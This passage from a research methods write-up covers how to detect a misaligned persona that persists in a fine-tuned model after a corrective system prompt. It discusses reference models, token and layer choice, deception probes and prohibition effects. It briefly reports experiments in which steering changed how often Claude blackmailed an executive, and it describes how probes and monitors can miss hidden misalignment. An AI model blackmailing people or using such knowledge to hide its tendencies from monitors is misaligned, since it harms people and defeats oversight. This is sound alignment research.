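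Here m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the 400 answers are equivalent to about 68 independent ones, and the bound rises to 4.4%. If the answers to each question were always all aligned or all misaligned, there would effectively be only eight independent observations and the bound would be 31%. The researcher cannot estimate ρ from a run with no misaligned answers, and so has to estimate it from the same model without the corrective prompt.

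Nadaf treats the question, rather than the answer, as the unit of statistical inference. With a fixed budget, asking 400 different questions once each gives more information about general behaviour than asking eight questions 50 times each. The answers should also be sampled randomly, because a model that always picks its most likely next token gives the same answer every time a question is repeated.

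### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

A model may become more inclined to give a misaligned answer long before it gives one in a few hundred samples. The log-probability margin can detect such a change without any sampling. For each question qᵢ, the researcher prepares a misaligned answer aᵢ⁺ and an aligned answer aᵢ⁻ of similar length, then computes the probability that the model assigns to each. With the system prompt s included, the margin over N questions is

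M = (1/N) Σ [log p(aᵢ⁺ | s, qᵢ) − log p(aᵢ⁻ | s, qᵢ)]

For example, suppose M is −40 for the original model and −25 for the medical model, both under the corrective prompt. Relative to the aligned answers, the misaligned ones are about e¹⁵, or three million, times more likely in the medical model than in the original. They are still so unlikely that the researcher would never see these exact answers in a sample.

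Nadaf, who used the margin without a corrective prompt, prefers it to judged rates for three reasons. The judge gave only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the share of answers scoring below 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. The judged rates also did not separate models trained on insecure code (1.8–5.2% misaligned) from those trained on the same code with an educational purpose (4.5–8.0%), although the educational framing should have produced less misalignment. Finally, the margin is differentiable, unlike a judged rate, so researchers can calculate how a small change in the weights would affect it.

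The margin can rise simply because fine-tuning changed the model's style and made the aligned answer less likely, so the likelihoods of the aligned and misaligned answers should be reported separately. In Nadaf's experiments, training on the educational code also raised the margin on average. The medical model's margin should therefore be compared with that of a harmless fine-tune under the same prompt.

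### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Another approach estimates how often the model would produce any harmful answer, including ones that nobody wrote in advance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing why small samples mislead. They gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. After 10,000 samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

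Their method replaces most of that sampling with steering along a harmful direction, which makes harmful answers common, and then corrects for the change. If q is the steered model, p the real one and c the full input, including any system prompt, the estimated probability of harm from k steered answers is

P(harm | c) ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge marks answer xᵢ as harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 100 times more likely under steering than in the real model counts as one hundredth of an answer. To keep the two models from drifting too far apart, Angell and colleagues blend their predictions or switch back to the real model after the first few tokens. They can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

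The researcher could apply this to the medical model under its corrective prompt, steering with the persona direction. The estimate may be too low if the unsteered model misbehaves in ways the steered one rarely does, so it would be wise to repeat it with a different harmful direction. The judge also has to be very accurate. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, wrongly flagging one ordinary answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false flags for every real case. Each estimate applies only to one exact wording, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

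These measures can affect how to interpret a persisting activation. If the questions with the highest activation also have the highest margins or the highest probabilities of harm, the tendency does appear in behaviour, and ordinary sampling was too coarse to detect it. If the activation is high but neither measure rises above its reference value, the claim that the activation persists despite good behaviour is much stronger.

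### How well corrective prompts work

Researchers tried repairing fine-tuned models with system prompts before emergent misalignment was discovered. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics problems, which raised its rate of fully harmful answers from 2.75% to 11% on a set of 400 harmful requests. Adding a safety prompt at inference cut the rate to about 1%. But the prompt failed to protect the model when it was also used during training, and the rate was then 18%. Even when the prompt was added only at inference, an automated jailbreak attack succeeded on 15% of requests, compared with 2% for the original model under the same prompt.

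A corrective prompt has more to overcome when the training itself is harmful. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced this to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. Even with the prompt, the trained model would fail the behavioural check. A researcher could still measure activations on its aligned answers, but any tendency they revealed would not be hidden, because the model acts on it in about a quarter of cases.

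Prompting also seems to restore less alignment the longer a model has trained on the data that misaligned it. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, studied weird generalization, in which narrow and often harmless training data broadly changes a model's persona. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless biographical facts that matched Hitler, then tried to undo the effect by placing examples of normal assistant answers in the prompt. The examples recovered about 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

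The form of a correction can matter as much as its content. Berczi and colleagues trained another version to adopt the Hitler persona only when certain formatting tags were present. Normal answers with the tags reduced the rate at which it identified as Hitler from 60% to zero, but normal answers without the tags raised it to 72%. Dubiński and colleagues tested a range of system prompts on similar models. The models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without a system prompt and between 3% and 19% with one, in no clear pattern. In models trained with an inoculation prompt, even an instruction to adopt a helpful, harmless and honest character increased misalignment. So a prompt that sounds corrective may make a model worse, and one that passes the test may still fail when the conversation contains other cues.

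A system prompt that nobody chose can also make a model's answers more misaligned. When the developer supplies no system prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's chat template inserts a line identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. In one experiment, this line was included in all 10,000 examples used to fine-tune the model on ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time with the identity line and 2% without it, and two further training runs showed a similar gap. The original model gave no misaligned answers in either case. Some of the gap reflects a fall in coherence, because the rates are 3.5% and 1.9% when all answers are counted.

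On the standard eight questions, the identity line made almost no difference. The effect came from 18 questions asking for practical advice, such as whether to buy falling shares with a credit card. Leaving the system prompt blank would have added the line automatically, so the apparent baseline would have been the more misaligned condition. Researchers should check the exact text that reaches the model in every condition, including the one meant to have no system prompt.

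## Measuring activation under the system prompt against the right reference

Once the medical model gives aligned answers under its corrective prompt, the researcher can measure its activations along the persona direction. To tell whether a projection of 6 is high or low, the researcher needs to compare it with measurements from several models under several prompts.

### Three models under three prompts

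The design compares the misaligned fine-tune with two reference models, the original model and a benign fine-tune that had the same training but with correct answers in place of the wrong ones. All three receive the same questions with no system prompt, with the corrective prompt, and with a neutral prompt of the same length. The persona direction, the layer and the choice of tokens must be the same in all nine conditions.

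The average projections in this table are invented:

| Model | No system prompt | Neutral prompt | Corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned fine-tune | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Benign fine-tune | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Original model | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |

The design includes a neutral prompt because almost any change of prompt moves a model's activations. In the example, the neutral prompt lowers the misaligned model's projection from 10 to 9, so one of the four points lost under the corrective prompt may be unrelated to that prompt's instructions. The neutral prompt may lower the projection because the medical model's training examples had no system prompt, so adding any system prompt makes the conversation less like them.

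The neutral prompt should be about as long as the corrective one because length alone can change a reading. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) scored system prompts for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by projecting activations onto persona vectors. Shorter prompts produced larger scores, positive or negative, than longer prompts with the same meaning. The researchers suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but this fits poorly with their method, which took each score from the prompt's final token. They also needed complete, properly punctuated sentences to get stable scores, so the neutral prompt, which could describe a company's opening hours, should match the corrective one in sentence structure and punctuation.

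### The persisting share

Let P(m, s) be the average projection of model m under system prompt s. For a reference model r, the persisting share is

S = [P(misaligned, corrective) − P(r, corrective)] / [P(misaligned, none) − P(r, none)]

The remaining share is the fraction of the misaligned model's excess activity over the reference that persists under the corrective prompt. It is 0 if the prompt brings the model's activity to the reference level, and 1 if the gap is as large as without the prompt. It is negative if the misaligned model drops below the reference, and above 1 if the prompt widens the gap.

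The invented numbers give very different results depending on the reference:

- With no reference, the share is 6 / 10 = 60%.
- With the original model, it is (6 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 25%.
- With the benign fine-tune, it is (6 − 5.5) / (10 − 5) = 10%.

The 60% has no clear meaning because the projection's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every reading in the table would raise the 60% to 16 / 20 = 80% and leave the other two figures unchanged.

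Subtracting the original model's reading removes the activity that the questions and the prompt produce without any fine-tuning. In the example, the corrective prompt raises the original model's reading from 2 to 4, perhaps because it mentions the harm it forbids. Four of the misaligned model's six points would therefore appear even without training on the bad medical data.

Comparing against the benign fine-tune removes both this activity and the effect of training on medical answers, correct or not. That effect is 3 points without a prompt and 1.5 points with the corrective prompt. The comparison leaves only half a point that is specific to training on wrong answers.

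If the denominator uses the neutral prompt instead of no prompt as the starting condition, the share against the benign fine-tune becomes (6 − 5.5) / (9 − 5) = 12.5%. This version isolates the effect of the corrective content better because it compares two prompted conditions.

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, which happens here if the direction barely separated the misaligned model from the reference in the first place. Nadaf reports a ratio only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero, because in simulations the estimates were otherwise too erratic to be informative. The same rule suits the persisting share. The researcher should also report the numerator with its own interval, which can be computed by repeatedly resampling the questions. If the half-point gap had a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.5, the share would lie anywhere from −10%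 to 30% even with a perfectly known denominator, so the result would be compatible with no persisting activation.

The formula works better for projections than for SAE latents. A latent's activity cannot fall below zero, so a latent that is inactive in the original model stays at zero even if the prompt moves the model's activations towards it. Subtracting that zero would remove nothing, although the same prompt might activate the latent in the misaligned model.

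### What each reference can and cannot remove

Subtracting the reference model's projection under the same prompt removes the prompt's effect completely if the prompt adds the same vector t to both models' activations. Each projection then changes by t · u, where u is the unit vector in the persona direction, and the two changes cancel.

Some evidence suggests that prompts act roughly like this. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under different instructions. They looked for the simplest transformation that turned the activations under one instruction into those under another. Much of the change was a shift common to all inputs, or a rotation with uniform rescaling. A common shift would cancel in the subtraction, but a rotation generally would not, because its effect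 on a projection depends on the original activation.

Their comparisons were between prompts within a single model, so they do not show that a prompt shifts a model and its fine-tune equally. The neutral prompt partly tests this. In the table, it lowers the misaligned model's projection by 1 and leaves the benign fine-tune's unchanged, so the assumption of equal shifts is off by a point. The half-point gap that remains under the corrective prompt is smaller than that error, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

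The benign fine-tune is necessary because narrow training changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the average difference to a model's activations made it produce text resembling the fine-tuning data in format and general content. A misaligned medical model's activations could therefore differ from the original model's on every question, including ones about money or politics, simply because it was trained on thousands of medical answers.

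Vetter and colleagues used a benign fine-tune as their reference when they searched for misalignment features. They trained each of four models on correct and on subtly harmful versions of medical, legal and security data, with 5,400 examples in each set. Models trained on the harmful versions had misalignment rates between 17% and 35%, compared with at most 0.42% for those trained on the correct versions. Even with this reference, most of the features with the largest differences between the two kinds of fine-tune had no apparent connection with alignment, and many responded to the structure of a conversation or to particular tokens. A benign reference therefore does not ensure that a direction tracks misalignment.

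Subtracting the benign model's activity can also remove too much. Harmless training sometimes raises measured misalignment, and if the benign model has acquired a little of the same tendency, the subtraction hides that part of it in the misaligned model. The researcher should check the benign model's answers as carefully as the misaligned model's, and report the share against both references. A share that is large against both is much better evidence than one that is large only against the original model, because the latter could come from medical fine-tuning in general.

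Training each fine-tune several times also helps, because a small gap in activation between one misaligned run and one benign run may be no larger than the gap between two benign runs.

### Which tokens to read

A conversation contains system-prompt tokens, question tokens and response tokens, and the persona direction may mean something different on each. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three common options: the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the last token of the prompt.

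Activations on the system prompt cannot depend on the question, because each token's activations in these models depend only on that token and those before it, so 400 questions would give the same reading 400 times. Vetter and colleagues leave these tokens out of their averages because they reflect fixed instructions rather than the model's behaviour. Karny and colleagues did measure activations at the end of the system prompt, but to predict what kind of chatbot the prompt would create. For five of their eight traits, including toxicity, the trait strength specified in the prompt explained 73–90% of the variation in the score. A reading that closely follows the prompt's instructions is a poor way to find out whether the medical model departs from them.

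The last token before the response is a better place to measure activation, because all three models have processed exactly the same system prompt and question and have not yet written anything. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses this position in all its experiments to record the model's state before generation. But the measurement comes from a single token, which is usually part of the chat template. The assistant persona latent that OpenAI found is most active on this kind of token, so a measurement there may reflect the template more strongly than a measurement elsewhere.

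Most persona-vector studies average the projection over the response. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues validated this choice against alternatives that use prompt tokens. But an average can hide a brief spike. If the projection rises by 40 on five tokens of a 200-token answer, the average rises by only 1. The researcher should keep the projection for every token and report the highest values along with the average.

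The exact subset of response tokens probably matters less than the choice of prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested deception probes, which are classifiers trained to detect deception from activations, on several token subsets, such as the first five or all but the last ten. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the choice of subset explained 0.6% of the variance in performance and the choice of layer 2.7%, while the pair of system prompts used to train the probe explained 70.6%. The results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were similar. These probes were for another trait, but the results suggest that a researcher with limited time should try more prompts before more token subsets.

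### Whether the persona is active while the model reads the user

Averaging activations over the question and the response assumes that the persona is active on both, which an experiment in *Where is the Mind?* suggests is false. The experiment used the "assistant axis", a direction from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default assistant character, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Assistant Axis*. As a conversation gradually led Qwen 3 32B to talk as though it were conscious, the model's activations on its own tokens drifted away from the assistant end of the axis.

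The experimenters then repeated the conversation with a cap, which pushed the activations back towards the assistant end whenever they fell below a threshold. They applied the cap only while the model was generating its own tokens, and on those tokens the activations stayed near the assistant end. On the user's tokens, the activations were nearly identical with and without the cap. The experimenters infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user while it reads the user's message, and to represent its own character only while it writes.

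A second experiment suggests how the character survives the gap. Transformers store information about earlier tokens and use it when processing later ones. The experimenters edited the stored information for the model's own earlier tokens, moving it towards the assistant end. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the edit, and a language model every time with it. A low reading on the user's tokens would therefore not show that the persona had gone. Earlier answers in a conversation can also affect the measurement, so the simplest test uses a single question and answer.

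Both experiments are preliminary, and they concern the assistant axis in one model, not a misaligned-persona direction. Other evidence suggests that the assistant's character does affect how a model processes a user's message. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models a user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, cut off just before the result. Pretrained models treated the coin as roughly fair, but most chat models gave a higher probability to the result that led to the harmless task.

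Emergent misalignment weakened or reversed this preference, although the misaligned models' training examples contained only ordinary user requests. In the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model, the probability of the harmless result minus that of the harmful one was 0.08. It fell to about zero after training on bad medical advice and to −0.17 after training on risky financial advice.

The two findings may be compatible. The preference that Nguyen measured appears in roughly the final quarter of the Qwen models' layers, whereas Lu and colleagues read the assistant axis at a middle layer. For the medical model, it is safest to use the response tokens for the main result and report the question tokens separately. Combining them could dilute the signal from a persona that is active only in the response, and longer questions would dilute it more.

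### Which layer to read

A layer where the direction clearly separates good prompts from bad ones may have little influence on behaviour. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes a two-stage search that guards against choosing such a layer. The first stage uses 30 questions to measure how well projections at the last prompt token separate two opposite persona instructions at each layer. The second stage steers the model against the persona at each of the best layers and has a judge score the answers from 0 to 100.

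The two stages can give different results. For a sycophantic persona in Llama, layer 15 gave the best separation, but the steering test selected layer 16, where steering reduced the persona's score from 100 to 57. For a hallucinating persona in Gemma, projections at layer 42 separated the two instructions perfectly, but steering there lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Activity at such a layer might reflect the model's instructions but have little effect on what it writes.

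Middle layers are a reasonable place to start. Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment features were clearest there, while early layers mostly reflected the structure of the prompt and later ones the structure of the output. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that the change caused by a new instruction grew almost steadily with depth, from at most 0.01 on their scale in the earliest layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. In later layers, the reference therefore also has to remove more prompt-related activity, and a slight mismatch between the models will distort the result more.

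The researcher should report results for the layer chosen using the steering tests and for the layers next to it. A persisting share of 40% at layer 24 is not very convincing if the share is zero at layers 23 and 25.

### Free generation or a fixed response

If each model writes its own answers, a difference in activations may come from what the answers are about. Part of the medical model's fall from 10 to 6 could be due to the change of subject from bank robbery to freelance work.

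Free generation can also make the persisting share too small. Under the corrective prompt, all the models give similar answers, so the effect of the answers' text largely cancels in the numerator. Without the prompt, the misaligned model gives bad answers while the reference gives good ones, and this difference in text inflates the denominator. If 3 of the misaligned model's 10 points came from the text of its bad answers, removing them would raise the share against the benign fine-tune from 0.5 / 5 = 10% to 0.5 / 2 = 25%.

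The remedy is to give every model the same response in every condition and read the activations as the model processes it. Nadaf's extraction method uses identical tokens for the same reason. In most conditions of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B writes its own response. In one, the user asks for a hint about the model's secret word and the model is given a fixed, neutral reply, so a single pass through the text yields the activations without random sampling.

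Fixed responses create a different problem, because a model may be processing text it would never have generated. An aligned answer is evidence that the speaker is well behaved, so the misaligned model's persona activation may fall as it processes more of the answer, even without a corrective prompt. A fixed misaligned answer could raise the activation in all three models.

A good compromise is to sample aligned answers from the misaligned model under its corrective prompt and use them in all nine conditions, so that the text matches what the model writes in the condition of most interest. The researcher should also record the probability each model assigns to the text, because a large difference suggests that the text is unfamiliar to one of them. Measuring activation at the last token before the response avoids this problem, because there is no response text at that point.

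Freely generated answers are still worth collecting because they show what happens in normal use. The medical model gives many aligned answers even without its corrective prompt, and comparing these with its aligned answers under the prompt removes most of the difference in content. However, the persona may have been less active than usual during the aligned unprompted answers, which would weaken this comparison.

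### Testing the projection within one prompt type

A projection can appear to predict behaviour when it only distinguishes types of prompt. Chen and colleagues found that persona-vector projections correlated with how strongly a model expressed a trait. But they acknowledged, as Nadaf points out, that the correlations came mostly from differences between types of prompt, and that controlling for prompt type weakened them.

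Suppose that 50 answers under evil prompts have projections near 10 and evil ratings near 80, while 50 answers under kind prompts have projections near 0 and ratings near 5. The correlation across all 100 answers will be close to 1, even if the answers with higher projections among the 50 under evil prompts are no more evil than the rest of that group.

Much of the evidence linking persona vectors to behaviour compares different kinds of prompt in this way. In Sun and Zhang's games, prompts that encouraged altruism produced higher projections and higher altruism ratings than prompts that encouraged self-interest. Su and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks invoking an evil persona strongly activated the evil vector, while direct malicious requests that failed left it near baseline. However, the two sets of prompts differed in wording as well as in success.

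A prompt can also cause the opposite failure, changing behaviour a good deal without moving the projection much. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports that telling models to be cynical lowered one of their empathy scores by as much as 0.74, while the largest shift from any persona prompt along the corresponding direction was only 0.055. These numbers are on different scales, but steering provides a comparison because it moved the score and the projection together in Llama and Mistral models. If the medical model's projection hardly changes under the corrective prompt, the prompt may be working through other directions. The researcher can steer the misaligned model until its answers improve as much as they do under the prompt, and see how far the projection moves.

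To answer the criticism about prompt types, the researcher has to keep the system prompt fixed and ask whether the projection predicts differences between questions. For each question qᵢ under the corrective prompt, the excess activation is

aᵢ = P(misaligned, corrective, qᵢ) − P(r, corrective, qᵢ)

The behavioural measure needs to vary even when every sampled answer is aligned, so the log-probability margin M is suitable:

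mᵢ = Mᵢ(misaligned, corrective) − Mᵢ(r, corrective)

The test is whether aᵢ and mᵢ are correlated. The type of prompt cannot produce this correlation because it is the same for every question. Subtracting each question's reference also removes much of the effect of subject matter, such as a question about poison that may raise the projection in every model.

A second test compares different answers to the same question. Without a corrective prompt, the medical model will answer some questions badly on one attempt and well on another, so the researcher can check whether the projection is higher at the start of the bad answers. The first few response tokens are the best place to measure, because the good and bad answers have not yet diverged very far. The last token before the response has identical activations on every attempt, and averaging over whole answers would bring back the problem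 of content.

Pairing measurements by prompt can reveal effects that an unpaired comparison would miss. Nadaf compared how strongly the first step of training on insecure code, and on the same code with an educational purpose, pushed a model towards misaligned answers. The two differed by about 0.5 standard deviations when Nadaf compared them prompt by prompt, but by only 0.08 when Nadaf treated them as separate samples. Most of the variation came from differences between prompts, which pairing removed.

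The test between questions needs a fairly large set of questions. With the standard eight, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 48 the threshold is about 0.28. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, a researcher needs about 85 questions.

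## Separating the persona from the words of the prompt

A model must represent malice to some degree to follow an instruction such as "do not be malicious". The words alone can therefore raise activity along the persona direction, as in the by-product reading, even in a model that has never misbehaved. The researcher needs to know how much of the medical model's activity comes from the words of the prompt.

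### How models process a negated word

Putting "not" before a concept does not remove the concept from a model's activations. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Attention carries information from "not" to the position of "amphibian". Attention in the middle layers then builds a representation of "not amphibian", which favours answers such as "mammal". To a lesser extent, this attention also weakens the representation of amphibians. But some attention heads in later layers respond to "amphibian" as if "not" were absent and favour answers such as "frog".

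These processes compete, and the one favoring the incorrect answer is often stronger. Llama preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one on 95.2% of the prompts without a negation but on only 50.5% of those with one. Yet adding "not" shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time, so the model was processing the word. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in the later layers, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 67.8%.

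Prohibitions can have a similar effect on what a model is likely to write. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models prompts that told them not to mention a particular word. The forbidden word often became more probable immediately after the instruction, especially when related text followed, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. They compared these probabilities with those from prompts without the instruction and those after a long stretch of further text. Neither comparison includes a prompt that mentions the word just as recently without forbidding it, so the word's appearance alone could explain the increase.

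### The white bear study

The most direct study of prohibited concepts inside a model is *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, by Rebecca Ramnauth and Brian Scassellati. It is named after a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. The study used 136 basic prompts across 17 categories of concept, including weapons, fraud and self-harm. Each prompt had five versions. One version left the concept out, one asked for it, one prohibited it by name, one prohibited a description of it, and one prohibited something unrelated, such as flowers.

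Ramnauth and Scassellati trained linear probes for each concept on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe converts a weighted sum of an activation's entries to a score between 0 and 1, and a high score means that the concept seems to be present. The average AUC was 0.86, so a probe scored a random example containing the concept above a random example without it about 86% of the time. The table gives the average scores for two ways of reading the activations, at the layers where the scores for prohibition by name and absence differed most.

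| Text added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Last token, layer 3 | Average over all tokens, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.389 | 0.160 |
| "Include white bear in the description." | 0.366 | 0.761 |
| "Do not mention white bear." | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." | 0.604 | 0.664 |

At the last token, prohibiting a concept by name raised the score by 0.278 compared with not mentioning it. The effect peaked in the first few layers and then faded. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model activates the concept while interpreting the instruction and weakens it later. Word order may be a simpler explanation. Activations in early layers mostly reflect nearby words, and the prohibition ends with the concept's name, while the request to include it ends with "in the description". That would explain why asking for a white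 bear scored no higher than not mentioning one.

When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged over all tokens, the increase was 0.632 and stayed high through most of the layers. This average includes the tokens that name the concept. If k of n tokens name it and have an average projection w, while the others have an average projection r, the overall average is

r + (k/n)(w − r)

If 4 of a corrective prompt's 40 tokens name some kind of harm and have projections of 12, while the rest have projections of 2, the average projection is 3. The harm words raise the average by 1, even if they don't affect any other token.

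A third set of readings, taken only at tokens associated with the concept, shows how much a probe can detect from words alone. At layer 0, before the model has done any processing, prohibited and requested concepts both scored 0.802. From layer 8 onwards, prohibited concepts scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower than requested ones. Telling the model to avoid a concept therefore changed the reading much less than naming the concept did.

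The indirect prohibitions were meant to rule out this explanation. They still raised the score, by up to 0.529 at the final layer, so repetition of the exact name cannot be the whole cause. But a prompt about large white arctic mammals describes a white bear, and the probes could be responding to that description. The effect also appeared in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, where the largest increases were 0.526 and 0.481. Those tests also used indirect prohibitions and averaged over all tokens, so the probes could be responding to the description there too.

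Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that none of the model's answers named a concept the prompt had prohibited, but their method excluded any answer that did. The comparison includes 375 of the 408 answers under direct prohibition. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the true rate would be 8%, close to the 10% for prompts that did not mention the concept.

The evidence for subtler leakage is also weak. On a similarity scale, answers were 0.012 closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt directly prohibited it than when the prompt left it out. But they were 0.0115 closer still under an unrelated prohibition, so prohibiting anything at all might account for the small increase. Excluding answers that name the concept complicates this comparison too, because it lowers the average similarity.

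The study notes that its results are correlational and that a probe can recover information the model does not use. Prohibiting a concept did not generally activate it more than asking for it, which would have been the strongest form of the white bear effect. The study's models were not misaligned, and its probes detected concepts, not personas. Its main lesson for the medical model is that an average over prompt tokens partly measures the prompt's vocabulary.

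### Measuring activations while the model writes something else

Measuring activations on unrelated text that the model writes after an instruction is a better way to separate the instruction's words from their effect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the written sentence and a vector for that word, with vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline.

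All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. The difference usually emerged in the second half of the layers and shrank near the end. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation fell back to the baseline by the final layer. In the Claude 3 models it was still above the baseline there, which Lindsey likens to an impulse to say the word. A concept can therefore be active in a model's middle layers without affecting the next token, so a researcher should check whether activity along the persona direction lasts into the final layers.

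Lindsey's main comparison does not show whether forbidding a thought activates it more than mentioning it does. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tested this with the "Jacobian lens", which assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Claude models again copied an unrelated sentence, and the researchers counted how often a target concept ranked first in the lens. It almost never did when the prompt didn't mention it. When the prompt only mentioned the concept, it ranked first in most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only slightly. Telling the model not to think about the concept produced about the same rate as only mentioning it.

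Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task produced a much lower rate than only mentioning the concept. So the wording of a corrective prompt could change the activation considerably, even if the answers are equally good. These results come from tasks about simple categories and arithmetic. A third task, counting the characters in a line, did not show the same pattern.

Post-training can also change how a model responds to a prohibition. In a related experiment with 40 concepts, when researchers told Claude not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" appeared near the top of the lens in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. In the pretrained version of the same model, they appeared in 17% and 30%. The reference for the medical model should therefore be the chat model that the developer fine-tuned, not its pretrained version.

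### Representing a trait, attributing it and acting from it

A model can represent malice because the word appears in the prompt, or because it attributes malice to someone, such as a villain in a story or a user asking for help with fraud. The representation can also help produce malicious answers. All three cases might raise the same projection, but only the last would make the medical model dangerous.

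In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used short stories to extract a vector for each of 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the emotion word itself, the early layers responded similarly whether the user reported feeling the emotion or denied it. By the late layers, the activation for the denied emotion had dropped to nearly zero. An early-layer measurement could therefore make a trait that the prompt rejects look active.

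Evidence that a language model tracks whose emotion is whose comes from texts about two people with different emotions. When the text referred to one of them again, the representation of that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the other's stayed low. In dialogues, the directions for the current speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's. But the current-speaker directions were very similar whether the speaker was the user or the assistant. If malice works in a similar way, a direction extracted from the model's own malicious answers would also be active while the model reads a malicious user's message, so activity during that message would not show that the model itself is acting from malice.

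Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion activity at the final token before the response had a correlation of 0.87 with activity during the response, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. To test whether the emotions affected behaviour, they steered the model in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive. Steering towards desperation increased blackmail, and steering towards calm reduced it. Unlike a probe score, this is evidence that the representation affects what the model does.

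The white bear probes and the experiments in which Claude copied a sentence measured only whether a concept was represented. In their leakage test, Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for an effect on behaviour, but the behaviour was writing about a topic, not acting on a trait. None of these studies used a misaligned-persona direction.

Researchers disagree about how well existing probes separate wording from intent. *Position* reports that two deception probes often flagged honest recitals, translations and sarcasm as deceptive, which suggests that the probes respond to content and framing. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues that probes detect intent to deceive, because the choice of training instructions affected performance far more than the subject matter, which explained only 2.5% of the variance. But different instructions also contain different words, so a probe that simply detected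 an instruction to lie would produce the same pattern.

### Control prompts

Three control prompts follow from this evidence:

- **The same prohibition, given to the original model.** The crossed design already includes this condition. It shows how far the words raise the projection without any misalignment.
- **A prompt that names only good conduct.** An example is "Give accurate advice that protects the user's health, money and safety." It must correct the medical model's answers as well as the prohibition does, or a change in behaviour could explain a change in activation.
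- **An unrelated prohibition.** "Do not mention flowers" tests whether prohibitions in general raise the projection. On its own it would leave the medical model misaligned, so the researcher should add it to the good-conduct prompt.

In the table below, the gap is the misaligned model's projection minus the original model's under the same prompt. The by-product column assumes that the activity is a by-product of the prompt's wording. If it is instead a by-product of medical fine-tuning in general, a gap could remain under every prompt, and the benign fine-tune should show it too.

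| System prompt | By-product reading (wording) | Mask reading | Selection reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibits malice | Both models rise by a similar amount, with little or no gap | A clear gap | A small gap, or one that does not affect the answers |
| Names only good conduct | Both models are lower, with little or no gap | The gap remains | The gap shrinks further, because the prompt describes another character |
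| Good conduct plus an unrelated prohibition | Both stay low, unless the direction responds to prohibitions in general | The gap remains | The gap stays small |

These controls are better at distinguishing the wording explanation from the other two than at telling the mask and selection explanations apart. A gap that remains under all three prompts could still have no effect on the answers, and testing for an effect requires an intervention.

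A fourth prompt could mention malice without forbidding it, for example by stating that some users ask about malicious software. If this raises the original model's projection as much as the prohibition does, the mention alone is enough to explain the increase. The researcher can also vary how many times the corrective prompt mentions harm. If the projection rises with each repetition while the answers stay the same, it probably reflects the prompt's vocabulary.

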